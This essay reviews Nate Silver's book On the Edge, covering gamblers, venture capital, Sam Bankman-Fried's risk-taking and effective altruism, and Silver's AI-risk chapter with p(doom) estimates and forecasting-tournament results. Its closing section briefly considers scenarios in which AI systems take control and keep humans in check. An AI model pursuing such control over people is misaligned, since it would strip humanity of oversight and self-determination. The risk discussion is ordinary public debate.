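# Nate Silver on risk-takers, effective altruism and AI risk: On the Edge and after

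## Nate Silver, his book and its two rival cultures

Nate Silver (born 1978) is an American statistician and writer who became famous for his election forecasts. He started with baseball, building PECOTA while working as a consultant in Chicago. The system projects a player's future from the careers of similar players, and he sold it to the publisher Baseball Prospectus for a share of the business. In 2004 he quit consulting and lived mostly on online poker. In late 2006 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted payments to gambling sites. Weak players left, and the games became much harder to beat. Silver says in his book's introduction, excerpted in WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), that this got him interested in politics because he wanted the people responsible to lose their jobs too.

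Silver founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in March 2008, and that November his model correctly predicted the presidential winner in 49 of the 50 states. The site moved to the New York Times, then ESPN, then ABC News, and he left in 2023. He now publishes his election model in a newsletter, Silver Bulletin.

Silver also has a stake in prediction markets, which he writes about. In July 2024 Polymarket (2024), a market where people bet real money on news events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, announced that he was joining its advisory board. Later that month he told the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), that he was now "officially a champion of prediction markets". He also warned that traders can trust a price merely because they suppose other traders know something. Weatherby and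 Recht (2024), in *The Bookmaker*, a hostile review in The Point, call the job a plain conflict of interest, since Silver's articles can move the betting. Silver himself told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that his model sometimes moves prediction markets, which is a reason not to feed their prices back into it. None of this shows that he has bent a forecast to suit Polymarket, but he does have an interest in the success of the markets he praises.

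### The book

Silver published *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* in August 2024, after three years' work and, by his count, conversations with about 200 people. Silver (2024), in *On the edge*, starts with Part 1, "Gambling", which has four chapters on poker, casinos and sports betting. A "Halftime" follows, with a chapter numbered 13, out of sequence, on thirteen habits of successful risk-takers. Part 2, "Risk" (chapters 5 to 8), covers venture capital, crypto, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good) and the ruin of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who funded it. Chapter ∞, "Termination", is about whether AI could destroy civilisation, and chapter 1776, "Foundation", closes the book. Silver told Walt Hickey, a former FiveThirtyEight colleague, in *Nate Silver, On The Edge* (2024) that AI had only a minor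 place in the outline. A planned chapter on COVID shrank to a page and a half.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. ABC News' *Nate Silver makes a compelling case for taking more risks* found the argument persuasive, while National Review's *Nate Silver's Latest Doesn't Glitter* (2024) complained that the book tries to do too much and has no unifying theme. The most detailed response was *Book Review*, a four-part essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, a former sports bettor and trader who now writes mainly about AI. Mowshowitz found no errors in what Silver wrote about gambling, but trusted him less the further the book moved from that subject.

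### The River and the Village

A clash of two cultures is meant to hold all this together. The River is Silver's name for analytical, fiercely competitive people who decide by weighing odds. He told Hickey that he first thought of calling it a pool but wanted a word for something that sprawls. It includes poker players, sports bettors, quantitative and crypto traders, tech founders and the venture capitalists who fund them. He puts the effective altruists further upstream, along with the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning and centred on the Bay Area and the internet. The Village is the liberal establishment of academia, media and government, and his stock examples are Harvard and the New York Times.

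The book sorts the River's habits into a cognitive cluster and a personality cluster. The distinctive cognitive habit is decoupling, which means judging a question apart from its context. Silver's shorthand for it is separating the art from the artist. A clearer example comes from his 80,000 Hours interview, where he attacks the "13 Keys to the White House", a checklist by the academic Allan Lichtman whose criteria include whether a candidate is charismatic. Lichtman says Donald Trump is not. Silver says he would never vote for Trump, but that a man who hosted a reality TV show plainly has a kind of charisma. Decoupling here means not letting either judgment influence the other.

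The same cluster includes a preference for explicit models. Silver's own election model is several thousand lines of code and required perhaps 40 or 50 judgement calls. He tries to set the rules in advance so that his hopes for the result can't influence them later, and he uses the output more to discipline his thinking than to get an authoritative answer.

The personality cluster consists of competitiveness, contrarianism and risk tolerance. The book distinguishes contrarianism from independence in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Someone who picks chocolate because they like it is independent, while someone who picks it because you picked vanilla is contrarian. Silver thinks outsiders often mistake independence for contrarianism.

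Risk tolerance is the weakest item on the list, as Silver partly admits. In his introduction, he notes that researchers disagree about whether people have a general appetite for risk or take risks only in particular areas of life. His example is Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor on President Biden's COVID advisory board, who avoided indoor restaurants for fear of long COVID but rode a motorcycle. If willingness to take risks at poker doesn't extend to founding a company, the River is a less unified group than its name suggests.

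Silver dates the open break between the two cultures to the 2016 election, after which, he says, everyone got angry with everyone. Part of this was personal. FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 29 percent chance, well above other prominent forecasts, and some people were furious with Silver while others thanked him for a winning bet. The book also describes longer-running quarrels over tech regulation and deference to experts, and between tech bosses and their more progressive employees. These quarrels reflect a difference in temperament. The Village works by consensus and group loyalty, while Riverians are individualists who distrust political parties. Villagers think the River is naive about politics, especially the danger of Trump, and Riverians think the Village lets its politics corrupt its expertise.

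Silver told Hickey that both sets of criticisms are "mostly true", but his sympathies are clearly with the River. In the book, he calls its people "my tribe" and says the River is winning, which he thinks is mostly good. He adds that success has made some of them arrogant, and that a survey of the River would probably find more Harris voters than Trump voters.

### Expected value and equilibrium

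The habit that best defines the River is thinking in expected value (EV), the average outcome of a choice with each possible result weighted by its probability. Weatherby and Recht give the example of a bet offered in November 2016 that pays you $500 if Trump wins and costs you $100 if he loses. If you put his chances at 2 percent, the bet's EV is 0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $100, a loss of $88. At Silver's 29 percent, it is 0.29 × $500 − 0.71 × $100, a gain of $74, so the bet is worth taking even though you will probably lose.

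Silver gave a much more extreme example of that last point in the 80,000 Hours interview. In a World Series of Poker with 10,000 entrants, an average player has a 1-in-10,000 chance of winning, and the best player in the world has perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance. If entry costs $10,000 and, for simplicity, the winner takes the whole $100 million, the average player's ticket is worth what it cost and the best player's is worth $100,000. That is a superb bet for the best player, but it loses 999 times in 1,000. At one tournament a year, the best player would need nearly 700 years for an even chance of winning a single title.

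So results, good or bad, are a poor guide to skill. Silver worries especially about what he calls winners' tilt. Tilt is poker slang for playing emotionally, usually after losses, but he thinks winning a couple of contrarian bets can do as much damage. He suggests that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel may have become overconfident from winning theirs.

The problem applies to forecasters too. Rob Wiblin, the host, asked Silver about a paper estimating that a forecaster who is right 75 percent of the time would need 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to show with 95 percent confidence that he beats random guessing. Silver was scornful. He said that his forecasts also cover primaries, congressional races and sport, and that even one election can be informative. In 2016 some models gave Trump about a 0.1 percent chance. His victory was 290 times as likely under a 29 percent forecast as under one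 of those, so a person who began with equal trust in both models should have abandoned the second after that one result. This is right, but it helps much less with Wiblin's follow-up about two sensible models that give 29 and 27 percent, because a single result provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

Expected value calculations take the odds as given, but the odds often depend on what other people do. For those cases Silver uses equilibrium, the state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. He illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. If you always throw rock, I switch to paper, then you notice and switch to scissors, and the cycle continues. It stops if both players choose at random, throwing each option a third of the time. Any throw then wins, loses and ties equally often, so neither player can do better by changing. A player who tries to exploit a pattern, however,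 creates a new one for someone else to exploit.

He regards this as the more important of the two ideas because it describes a world in which eight billion other people are also pursuing their own EV. The common mistake is to assume that those people won't adapt. After Barack Obama's victories, some Democrats predicted decades of dominance based on demographic trends, forgetting that Republicans could seek new voters, as they successfully did under Trump. Similarly, if a government rescues banks from bad bets, some bank will, within years or decades, build the rescue into its models and bet accordingly. The argument is strongest, as Silver acknowledges, when people face the same problem repeatedly and have something to lose.

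### Objections to the scheme

The most common complaint about Silver's division between the River and the Village is that it leaves out nearly everyone. Weatherby and Recht find no place in it for autoworkers, librarians, schoolteachers or farmers. But Silver described the two groups to Hickey as rival elites, each perhaps half a percent of the population, and an account of elites can leave out most people.

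Mowshowitz's version of this objection is harder to dismiss. Trump obviously doesn't belong to the Village, and though he likes some kinds of risk, he doesn't think in probabilities, so he doesn't belong to the River either. His supporters hate the Village and mostly find the River alien. Mowshowitz calls this third camp the Wilderness and argues that the Village sees it as the real enemy and the River as a minor concern. If he is right, Silver's book is about the lesser of two conflicts. It would also change how we explain someone like Musk, whom Mowshowitz sees as a Riverian driven into the Wilderness. Silver has a more mundane explanation for why some tech billionaires back Trump, based largely on taxes, regulators and unions.

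It is also unclear whether the River is a single group. When Cowen objected that its branches are "very different groups", Silver conceded that effective altruists have the analytical skills but are less competitive. This weakens his case, since he defines the River by the combination of those two traits. The thirteen habits do little to unify the group either. Actuarial Review replaced "Riverians" with "actors" in several of them and found that they read just as well as advice for anybody. A list of habits that winners share also can't show that the habits made them win, unless we know how many losers had the same habits. Hickey raised the shortage of losers with Silver, who called it a fair criticism.

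Weatherby and Recht mainly argue that Silver has misidentified the winners. The people who reliably make money in a casino are its owners, who aren't gambling. Slot machines guarantee a profit by impoverishing the people who play them, and Weatherby and Recht read the book as showing that no evidence can persuade Silver there is anything wrong with that. That last claim seems unfair to Silver himself, whether or not it is fair to the book. A month before the review came out, he told Conversations with Tyler that if he were gambling czar he would probably ban slot machines, which he called deliberately addictive.

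But the same conversation supports the first half. Six or seven of the nine online sportsbooks in New York had limited Silver's bets. He said such firms will take a million-dollar bet from one customer and refuse a $50 bet on the same game from another who tends to win. So a skilled Riverian can have a real edge there that the sportsbooks won't let him use.

### Do venture capitalists take risks?

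Something similar is true in Silicon Valley. Venture capitalists talk constantly about risk, but Silver, criticizing his own tribe, told 80,000 Hours that the leading ones take rather little of it.

The most successful venture capital firms get first pick of founders, whereas American sports leagues give the worst team first pick of new players. Founders want the top firms' money and connections, so a firm's past success helps it succeed again. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the biggest, admitted this to Silver and shared some of the firm's figures. Silver concluded from them that almost every fund makes money and that the risk of ruin, a loss from which the bettor can't recover, is very low. His data come from one elite firm, so the finding may not apply to the hundreds of less successful ones.

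A venture fund faces less risk than a founder mainly because it diversifies. Suppose, for illustration, that each start-up has an independent 1-in-10 chance of a huge payoff. A founder who puts ten years into a single idea then has a 90 percent chance of missing out. A fund that backs 20 companies has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of missing every time, which falls to 1.5 percent if it backs another 20 the next year. In practice the fund is safer still, because many of its less successful companies return some or all of the money.

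The investors are also less contrarian than they like to think. Silver thinks only a couple of dozen people matter in the business. They buy into one another's companies at later stages, so each has to guess what the others will want to fund, and a promising founder who looks unusual can lose out because each investor expects the others to say no. Silver thinks the industry must be missing talent among women and among founders who are neither white nor Asian. Wiblin asked why a firm with so much money doesn't back such a person all the way, or pay founders a decent salary to spread the risk. Silver agreed that there was room for firms to try.

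Mowshowitz still thinks Silver accepted too much of the insiders' story about venture capital and credited its people with more of a good gambler's virtues than they have. Silver's own principles ought to make him suspicious of these returns as well, since in his experience an edge is almost never both large and lasting. He attributes the returns to the top firms' grip on the best founders, which he suspects will weaken. He said some later author may look back on 2024 as the peak.

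## Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism in the book

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was willing to risk everything and then did, largely with other people's money, whereas Silver's venture capitalists talk about risk but take little of it. He co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research and later the crypto exchange FTX. When some of Alameda's bets went bad, he covered them with FTX customers' deposits, according to Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*.

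FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026 (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court for a new trial (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026, relaying a CNN report).

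What is left of FTX has agreed to pay victims $12.7 billion, but Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried deserved no credit for money they might recover. A poker player would agree, because a bad bet doesn't become a good one when it pays off. FTX's customers also had never agreed to bet their money.

### Silver's interviews with Bankman-Fried

Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy. They talked over Zoom, in the Bahamas, at a dinner in Manhattan and at Bankman-Fried's parents' home in California as he prepared for trial. These chapters make up "a book within a book", billed as a play in five acts, though AOL's *Meet the next New World Order* finds no resemblance to a play. The Washington Examiner quotes Silver's suggestion that Bankman-Fried was perhaps the River's president, not merely a citizen of it. Mowshowitz worries that all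 this makes Bankman-Fried look more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism (EA), than he really was.

In these conversations, Bankman-Fried consistently said that anyone who isn't risking ruin is risking too little. He compared this to air travel, saying that if you never miss a flight, you're spending too much time in airports. Silver used to think the same about flights, but the comparison alarmed him because missing a flight is usually a tolerable loss and ruin isn't. Mowshowitz points out that nobody would use this reasoning to conclude that people who are still alive don't skydive enough.

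Silver and Bankman-Fried met in the Bahamas in December 2022, after Bankman-Fried had resigned and handed FTX over to bankruptcy lawyers. Bankman-Fried could still see the exchange's live trading records, and told Silver that this must not get out. Silver realised with some shock that Bankman-Fried was imagining FTX starting up again, with himself in a central role.

Four or five months before the trial, Silver asked Bankman-Fried what he would do if prosecutors offered him two years in prison, after which he would probably have to stay out of crypto but could found another company. Bankman-Fried said he'd have to think about it. If we count only years in prison and assume a conviction would bring the 25 years he eventually got, going to trial beats that deal only if the chance of conviction is below 2/25, or 8 percent. Even if he expected just ten years, the chance of conviction would have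 had to be below 20 percent.

Bankman-Fried may not have feared prison much. Silver told 80,000 Hours about his interview with Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried and quit before FTX existed. She said he had confided that prison didn't seem so bad because he had self-diagnosed anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure. Mac Aulay left because she thought he was a liability, so she isn't a neutral witness, but Silver heard similar things from other people close to him.

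### The repeated coin flip

Bankman-Fried made his best-known statement about risk in an interview with Tyler Cowen. He said he would press a button that had a 50 percent chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making it slightly more than twice as good, and that he would keep pressing it.

Suppose a successful press makes the world 2.1 times as good. The EV of one press is 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. The gains compound, so after ten presses the EV is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times the starting value. But the world survives only if all ten presses succeed, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they do, the world is about 1,668 times as good as before. After a hundred presses the EV is about 131 times the starting value, but the chance that the world survives is about 1 in 10³⁰.

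Silver said on Conversations with Tyler that Bankman-Fried was taking the St. Petersburg paradox literally. In that eighteenth-century puzzle, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and doubles the prize for every head. Each additional head doubles the prize but halves the probability of winning it, so every possible toss adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play.

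Gamblers deal with the problem by limiting their stakes. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of your money to stake on a favourable bet if you want your money to grow fastest over the long run. The share is p − q/b, where p is the chance of winning, q is the chance of losing and b is the profit on each dollar staked. In this case it is 0.5 − 0.5/1.1, or about 4.5 percent.

At that stake, a win raises your bankroll by 5 percent and a loss cuts it by about 4.5 percent, so one of each leaves you about 0.2 percent ahead. At double the stake, a win and a loss cancel out exactly. If you bet 20 percent each time, a win and a loss leave you with 1.22 × 0.80 = 0.976 of what you had, so you'll probably go broke slowly even though every bet is in your favour. If you bet everything, the first loss leaves you with nothing. The button doesn't allow partial stakes, so a Kelly bettor wouldn't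 press it.

Silver told 80,000 Hours that his own rule is to maximise expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. By that standard, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter for about $50 billion, however poor an investment, was a safer bet than Bankman-Fried's, because Musk could lose the money without going broke. The magazine Actuarial Review criticises people like Bankman-Fried for dwelling on expected value and ignoring the probability of ruin. Silver's account is more disturbing, because Bankman-Fried seemed almost proud of that risk when Silver interviewed him.

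Bankman-Fried may still have calculated correctly. Kelly betting treats every doubling of your money as equally valuable, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion matters as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion. If instead each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, staking everything does maximise EV. Bankman-Fried said this was true for him because he was going to give the money away. Silver suspects another reason, that his ambitions extended to the presidency.

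Rob Wiblin didn't find this believable. A billion dollars would pay for many of the things Bankman-Fried said he cared about, such as reducing the danger from AI, and someone with $10 billion would already struggle to find more to fund. Wiblin had therefore assumed that Bankman-Fried didn't mean what he said. Wiblin was wrong about what Bankman-Fried would do, but his objection is still a good one. A small donor who goes broke barely affects a cause, but Bankman-Fried was one of EA's largest funders, so his ruin also hurt the projects he was meant to be helping.

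### Bad judgement or bad values?

Silver told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried was "actually a pretty bad EV maximiser". Bankman-Fried seemed unable to imagine that Bitcoin might fall. He also insisted on testifying at his trial, which Silver, after talking to a crypto lawyer, thinks probably added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. That figure is a guess, but the evidence against Bankman-Fried was already strong, and Kaplan said that he repeatedly committed perjury while testifying. In the book, Silver's diagnosis is "impulsive overconfidence". Business Standard's reviewer describes a chapter of verbal sparring in which Silver confronts Bankman-Fried about his irrational approach to risk, and suggests that Silver finds this irrationality almost as unforgivable as the theft.

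Wiblin wondered whether the method was to blame at all. He wasn't inclined to reject EV as a theory, and thought it would be too extreme to give it up in practice because people are bad at it. His first answer was that people should check their estimates against common sense and other people's opinions. He also offered a different explanation, that Bankman-Fried had the wrong values. Anyone who calculates the EV of using customers' deposits should count the fact that this is stealing very heavily against it, but someone who doesn't mind stealing could do the arithmetic correctly and still decide to take the money.

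Wiblin also pointed out that FTX's depositors took the losses but had no share in the gains. Suppose you secretly bet $100 of someone else's money, with even odds of winning $50 or losing the whole $100. The bet has an expected value of −$25 if everyone's money counts, but it looks like +$25 to you if you keep the winnings and ignore the owner's loss.

Silver didn't really take up the argument about values. He also raised the question of whether Bankman-Fried had an urge to destroy himself, and told Mac Aulay's story about prison. But that story weakens Silver's verdict, because if prison didn't bother Bankman-Fried, he had less to lose by risking it than most people, and some choices that look like blunders were less foolish judged by his own values.

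The two explanations also apply to different parts of the story. Poor judgement can explain why Alameda lost so much money. But a better gambler could still have lied to customers, as Bankman-Fried did when he told them their funds were safe while he was spending them on real estate and political contributions.

### What Silver admires in effective altruism

Silver is fairly favorable to effective altruism, the movement that took Bankman-Fried's money. He told 80,000 Hours that most EAs really are altruistic and that they have persuaded very rich people to give large sums with some care about where the money goes. When Wiblin asked whether anyone does philanthropy better, Silver could suggest only the Gates Foundation. He guesses that a dollar spent on malaria nets in Africa does about 100,000 times as much good as one given to Harvard's endowment, and he is impatient with people who object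 to a billionaire's donation because they dislike the billionaire.

Silver is most sympathetic to effective altruists' willingness to put numbers on awkward choices. His example is a dog called Dakota, who ran into the New York subway about an hour before rush hour. The transit authority chose to stop the F train, one of the busiest lines between Manhattan and Brooklyn. If this delayed 50,000 people by 20 minutes each, they lost nearly 17,000 hours in total, or almost two years, before considering the chance that one passenger was an emergency worker on the way to a hospital. Stopping the train may still have been right, but Silver's point is that the authority was trading other people's time for a dog's life whether or not anyone did the sum.

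Silver would like governments to do more of these calculations, within limits set by individual rights. During the pandemic, Britain offered vaccines to the oldest people first and worked downwards, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. American officials tried to balance several goals in a complicated scheme that Silver thinks made no sense. Governments spend far more than charities, so he regards wasteful public spending as a neglected cause, and asks why a subway station costs 20 times as much in New York as in Paris. Wiblin replied that Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, already supports some groups working on such problems.

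### Trust, feedback and rough models

Silver's main complaint is that EAs are too trusting. Poker players and traders learn to be suspicious because they lose money when they misjudge someone, whereas a donor who misjudges a charity may never find out. In the book he quotes a description of EA in 2022 as "the world's biggest trust bubble". He attributed the phrase from memory to Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong. Silver thinks the level of trust has since fallen to about the right level, or is still slightly too high.

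This can't be the whole explanation, because investors with plenty of money at stake believed in Bankman-Fried too, evidently without checking whether he was sound. FTX's investors lost $1.7 billion, and the venture capital firm Sequoia had praised him highly. Silver told Conversations with Tyler that everybody thought Bankman-Fried was sound because everybody else seemed to, including Bill Clinton and Tony Blair.

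Some writers close to EA, including the blogger Scott Alexander, have responded that nobody could have known Bankman-Fried was a once-in-a-generation fraud. Silver answers that the dishonesty was in his main business, that there were plenty of signs, and that a movement that specialises in assessing risks should have assessed this one. Bankman-Fried had said on a popular podcast that he would gamble the world on a coin flip, and former colleagues at Alameda were unhappy with him. Wiblin had heard the coin-flip remark and dismissed it as "philosopher talk", and Silver agreed that people in these circles often say outrageous things as thought experiments.

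Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 crypto founders is running a serious fraud, and that early colleagues are ten times as likely to walk out on a fraud as on an honest founder. A walkout then raises the probability of fraud from 1 percent to about 9 percent. That is far too low to accuse anyone, but it is a good reason not to let the founder become one of your two biggest funders. So Alexander could be right that nobody could have foreseen the fraud, and EA should still have been more careful.

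The lack of feedback also affects how EAs use their models. Silver says people first admit that an estimate is rough, but later become too committed to it or pass it on without the caveat. He mentions attempts to weigh animals' welfare by neuron count, which would make an elephant worth more than a person.

Such errors matter more as the easy opportunities run out. If malaria nets are estimated to be roughly 100,000 times better than the alternative, they are still an excellent buy even if the estimate is ten times too high, but a project that looks 5 percent better may be worse. When Wiblin asked whether Open Philanthropy had reached that point, Silver said its charitable giving was probably still doing a lot of good.

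### Impartiality and rule utilitarianism

Silver also finds strict utilitarianism too demanding. Utilitarianism is the view that actions should be judged by how much they add to total wellbeing, and the strict version, which he associates with the philosopher Peter Singer, gives a stranger's wellbeing the same weight as your own or your family's. Silver dislikes the suggestion that someone who has given to charity should still feel guilty about a nice dinner and a bottle of wine, and thinks giving 10 percent of your income is a reasonable compromise.

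He also thinks strict impartiality can't last in a competitive world, because someone will eventually take advantage of people who won't favour or defend their own group. A football team that trains hard will beat one that just wants everyone to have fun. On Conversations with Tyler, he described Bankman-Fried as an extremely competitive man who took over a movement of less competitive people and easily outmanoeuvred them.

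Wiblin said that the natural conclusion would be for EAs to draw clearer boundaries and do more for the people inside them, which would attract criticism of its own. Silver's argument also conflates caring about people equally with trusting them equally. You can care equally about every child who might catch malaria and still be suspicious of the man who offers to pay for the nets. Bankman-Fried exploited EAs' trust in him as a colleague and donor, and they could have trusted him less without giving less to strangers.

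Silver is more attracted to rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. He likes that it takes account of equilibrium, meaning what happens once other people respond. If every exchange felt free to gamble with customers' deposits whenever the odds seemed good, customers would stop depositing money, even though a single secret gamble might look worthwhile to the person making it. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "almost ready to endorse" the theory, though he admits it makes the calculations harder.

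Wiblin raised a standard difficulty with rule utilitarianism, which is deciding how specific the rules should be. "Never use customers' money" is a clear rule, but someone under pressure will prefer "never use it unless you're sure you can pay it back", and can keep adding exceptions until the rule covers only the current case. They are then judging each act separately again. Wiblin didn't know how to solve this philosophically, but thought rule utilitarianism was still much better to advocate. Silver didn't offer a solution either.

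Wiblin replied more broadly that EA was meant to avoid these problems. He said that in its early days he saw it as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism, helping others a great deal when it takes little sacrifice, and to drop the parts that almost nobody accepts. Silver had no objection in principle, but still found more of Singer's thinking in the movement than he wanted.

### One movement or several?

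Silver thinks EA is trying to be too many things at once. He says you could tell most of the intellectual history of EA and the rationalists through 10 or 12 people, many of whom met in Oxford, in the Bay Area or online. Their interests were as different as animal welfare and prediction markets, and the contradictions become harder to ignore as the movement grows.

Silver also thinks EAs and rationalists are less alike than people assume. He describes EAs as reserved, well-spoken and worried about public relations, while rationalists say whatever is on their minds. One of Wiblin's friends wished this were true of EAs and wondered which ones Silver had been talking to, but Wiblin accepted that it was partly true. Silver would like EAs to be somewhat blunter, because he thinks saying unpopular things is often altruistic. Wiblin replied that EAs try to save their credibility for the problems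 they think matter most, and that controversy over anything else uses it up for no gain.

Silver is of two minds about this himself. He also faults EA for lacking political common sense. His example is a donor dinner that Bankman-Fried hosted at Eleven Madison Park, which Silver calls the world's most famously opulent vegan restaurant. Silver, who knows New York's restaurants well, says he could have suggested a restaurant that was just as good, a little cheaper and much less likely to produce a bad headline.

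Silver proposes breaking up the movement, as the American government broke up Standard Oil. There might be one organisation for philanthropy and another for threats to humanity's survival, or an American branch and an Oxford one, with a big conference each year to bring them together. One team could be careful about its image while another took up free speech. Wiblin was sympathetic. He said some people had thought from the start that the movement was too broad, and that outsiders still can't tell whether EAs are "the poverty people" or "the AI people".

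Separate names would clear up some of that confusion, and separate leaders might notice one another's mistakes. But these changes wouldn't do much about the danger Bankman-Fried posed unless the movements also had separate funders. Silver names only two major funders from before the collapse, Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Five small movements that depended on the same two men would all have been in trouble in November 2022.

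## AI risk and p(doom) in the book

Silver asks in the book what a person like Bankman-Fried might do with AI, given how much damage he could do with a crypto exchange. He answers in "Termination", which is 56 pages long. Mowshowitz lists Silver's sources on AI, who include Sam Altman, chief executive of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee. Silver also talked to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer who has warned about AI for 25 years and expects it to kill everyone.

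Silver isn't sure whether he is an optimist or a pessimist about AI, but in a passage Confino quotes, he calls people who dismiss the danger "ignorant" of both the scientific consensus and humanity's habit of pushing every technology as far as it will go. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog and is more worried than Silver, thinks "consensus" is too strong, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue and even about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. But he agrees that experts have never reacted this way to an invention before.

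Silver gave another reason for worry on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Engineers at OpenAI described their model to him as a big bag of numbers, and said they had some sense of how it worked but weren't sure why it did what it did.

He argues against panic partly because he thinks technology has historically done overwhelmingly more good than harm. In 2024 he also thought that a sudden leap in AI was becoming less likely. He told 80,000 Hours that developers might run out of human text to train on, and that going from near-human to superhuman ability could take much longer than reaching near-human ability. He partly expected a plateau, which didn't come, but he said he was trying not to give his own intuition much weight.

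Silver listened carefully to Yudkowsky but, according to McCluskey, decided that Yudkowsky was a bit too much of a hedgehog, a forecaster who relies on one big idea. Silver prefers models that leave more room for uncertainty, such as Cotra's.

### What counts as doom

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe. In the book, Silver puts his at 2 to 20 percent. He repeated that range on Mindscape and called it "kind of a punt". He said the consensus among people who study the question was 5 to 10 percent, and that he widened it because they define doom so differently and because the experts he had interviewed over three years couldn't agree.

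Definitions of doom differ widely. Work's New Age's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reader's account of the chapter, lists several that Silver considers. Doom might mean the death of every human and all other life on Earth, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, or a world where people survive but a coalition of AI systems makes the big decisions and keeps humans in check. Silver told Carroll that he finds the first pretty unlikely but thinks losing control of our lives to computers is "dangerously plausible".

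Suppose you think there is a 2 percent chance that AI kills everybody, a further 1 percent chance that it leaves a few thousand survivors, and a further 12 percent chance that everyone lives on under its control. Your p(doom) is then 2, 3 or 15 percent, depending on which of these outcomes the person asking counts as doom. Two people at opposite ends of Silver's range could therefore agree on how likely each outcome is and differ only in what they mean by "doom", so the range shouldn't be read as a margin of error around a single number.

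### Specialists and superforecasters

Even with a fixed definition, the estimates vary enormously. The best evidence for this in the book comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The organisers brought together superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and specialists in AI and other dangers. For months the participants forecast dozens of possible disasters and tried to change one another's minds, and the organisers paid those who succeeded. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

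The book defines doom as the loss of all but 5,000 people by 2100, and gives an average estimate of 8.8 percent for the specialists and 0.7 percent for the generalists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report lower figures from the tournament, with median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The book's figures may be means, which a few very high estimates can pull well above the median. In both sets of figures, the specialists' estimate is roughly ten times the generalists'. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

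Hardly anyone changed their mind. Silver writes that the people who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along", but McCluskey, who took part, says he got on well with his opponents, who all seemed sane and fairly competent. In the comments on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, another participant said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion at all, and that one member thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided it. A third participant, a sceptic, thought most of the worried camp had only a superficial grasp of machine learning. The organisers later ran a second exercise that focused on AI and gave people more time to work out why they disagreed.

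Rob Wiblin was surprised that Silver, a professional forecaster, sided with the AI experts. Silver said that specialists usually know more but reason worse, because they have a stake in the answer or have never studied forecasting. He thinks AI is an exception because many of its experts have spent time around the rationalists and know about the usual biases, so their extra knowledge should count in their favour. Wiblin objected that some people become AI experts because they already think AI is dangerous. Silver accepted this, but pointed to a survey that included engineers at AI companies, some of whom gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent.

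This view is generous to a community that Silver suspects of groupthink. Earlier in the same interview, he said that if he were funding work on AI risk, he would want more outsiders, including anthropologists, linguists and religious believers. The superforecasters were outsiders of a sort, but the complaints about the tournament are a good reason not to treat their 0.38 percent estimate as authoritative either.

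### The Technological Richter Scale

Some of the disagreement about doom is over how much AI will matter. To separate the two questions, Silver ranks inventions by how much they disrupt society, on a scale modelled on the Richter scale. Mowshowitz quotes the definitions at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

| Level | What it takes to qualify | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
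| 2 | You carry out the idea but don't spread it | A better way to brine a chicken, known only to your family |
| 3 | The idea enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | A first commercial sale |
| 5 | It succeeds and matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
| 6 | It disrupts its field and has some effect beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
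| 7 | It is among the leading inventions of a decade and changes daily life | Credit cards (low 7s), social media (high 7s) |
| 8 | It is a candidate for invention of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | It changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | It starts a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

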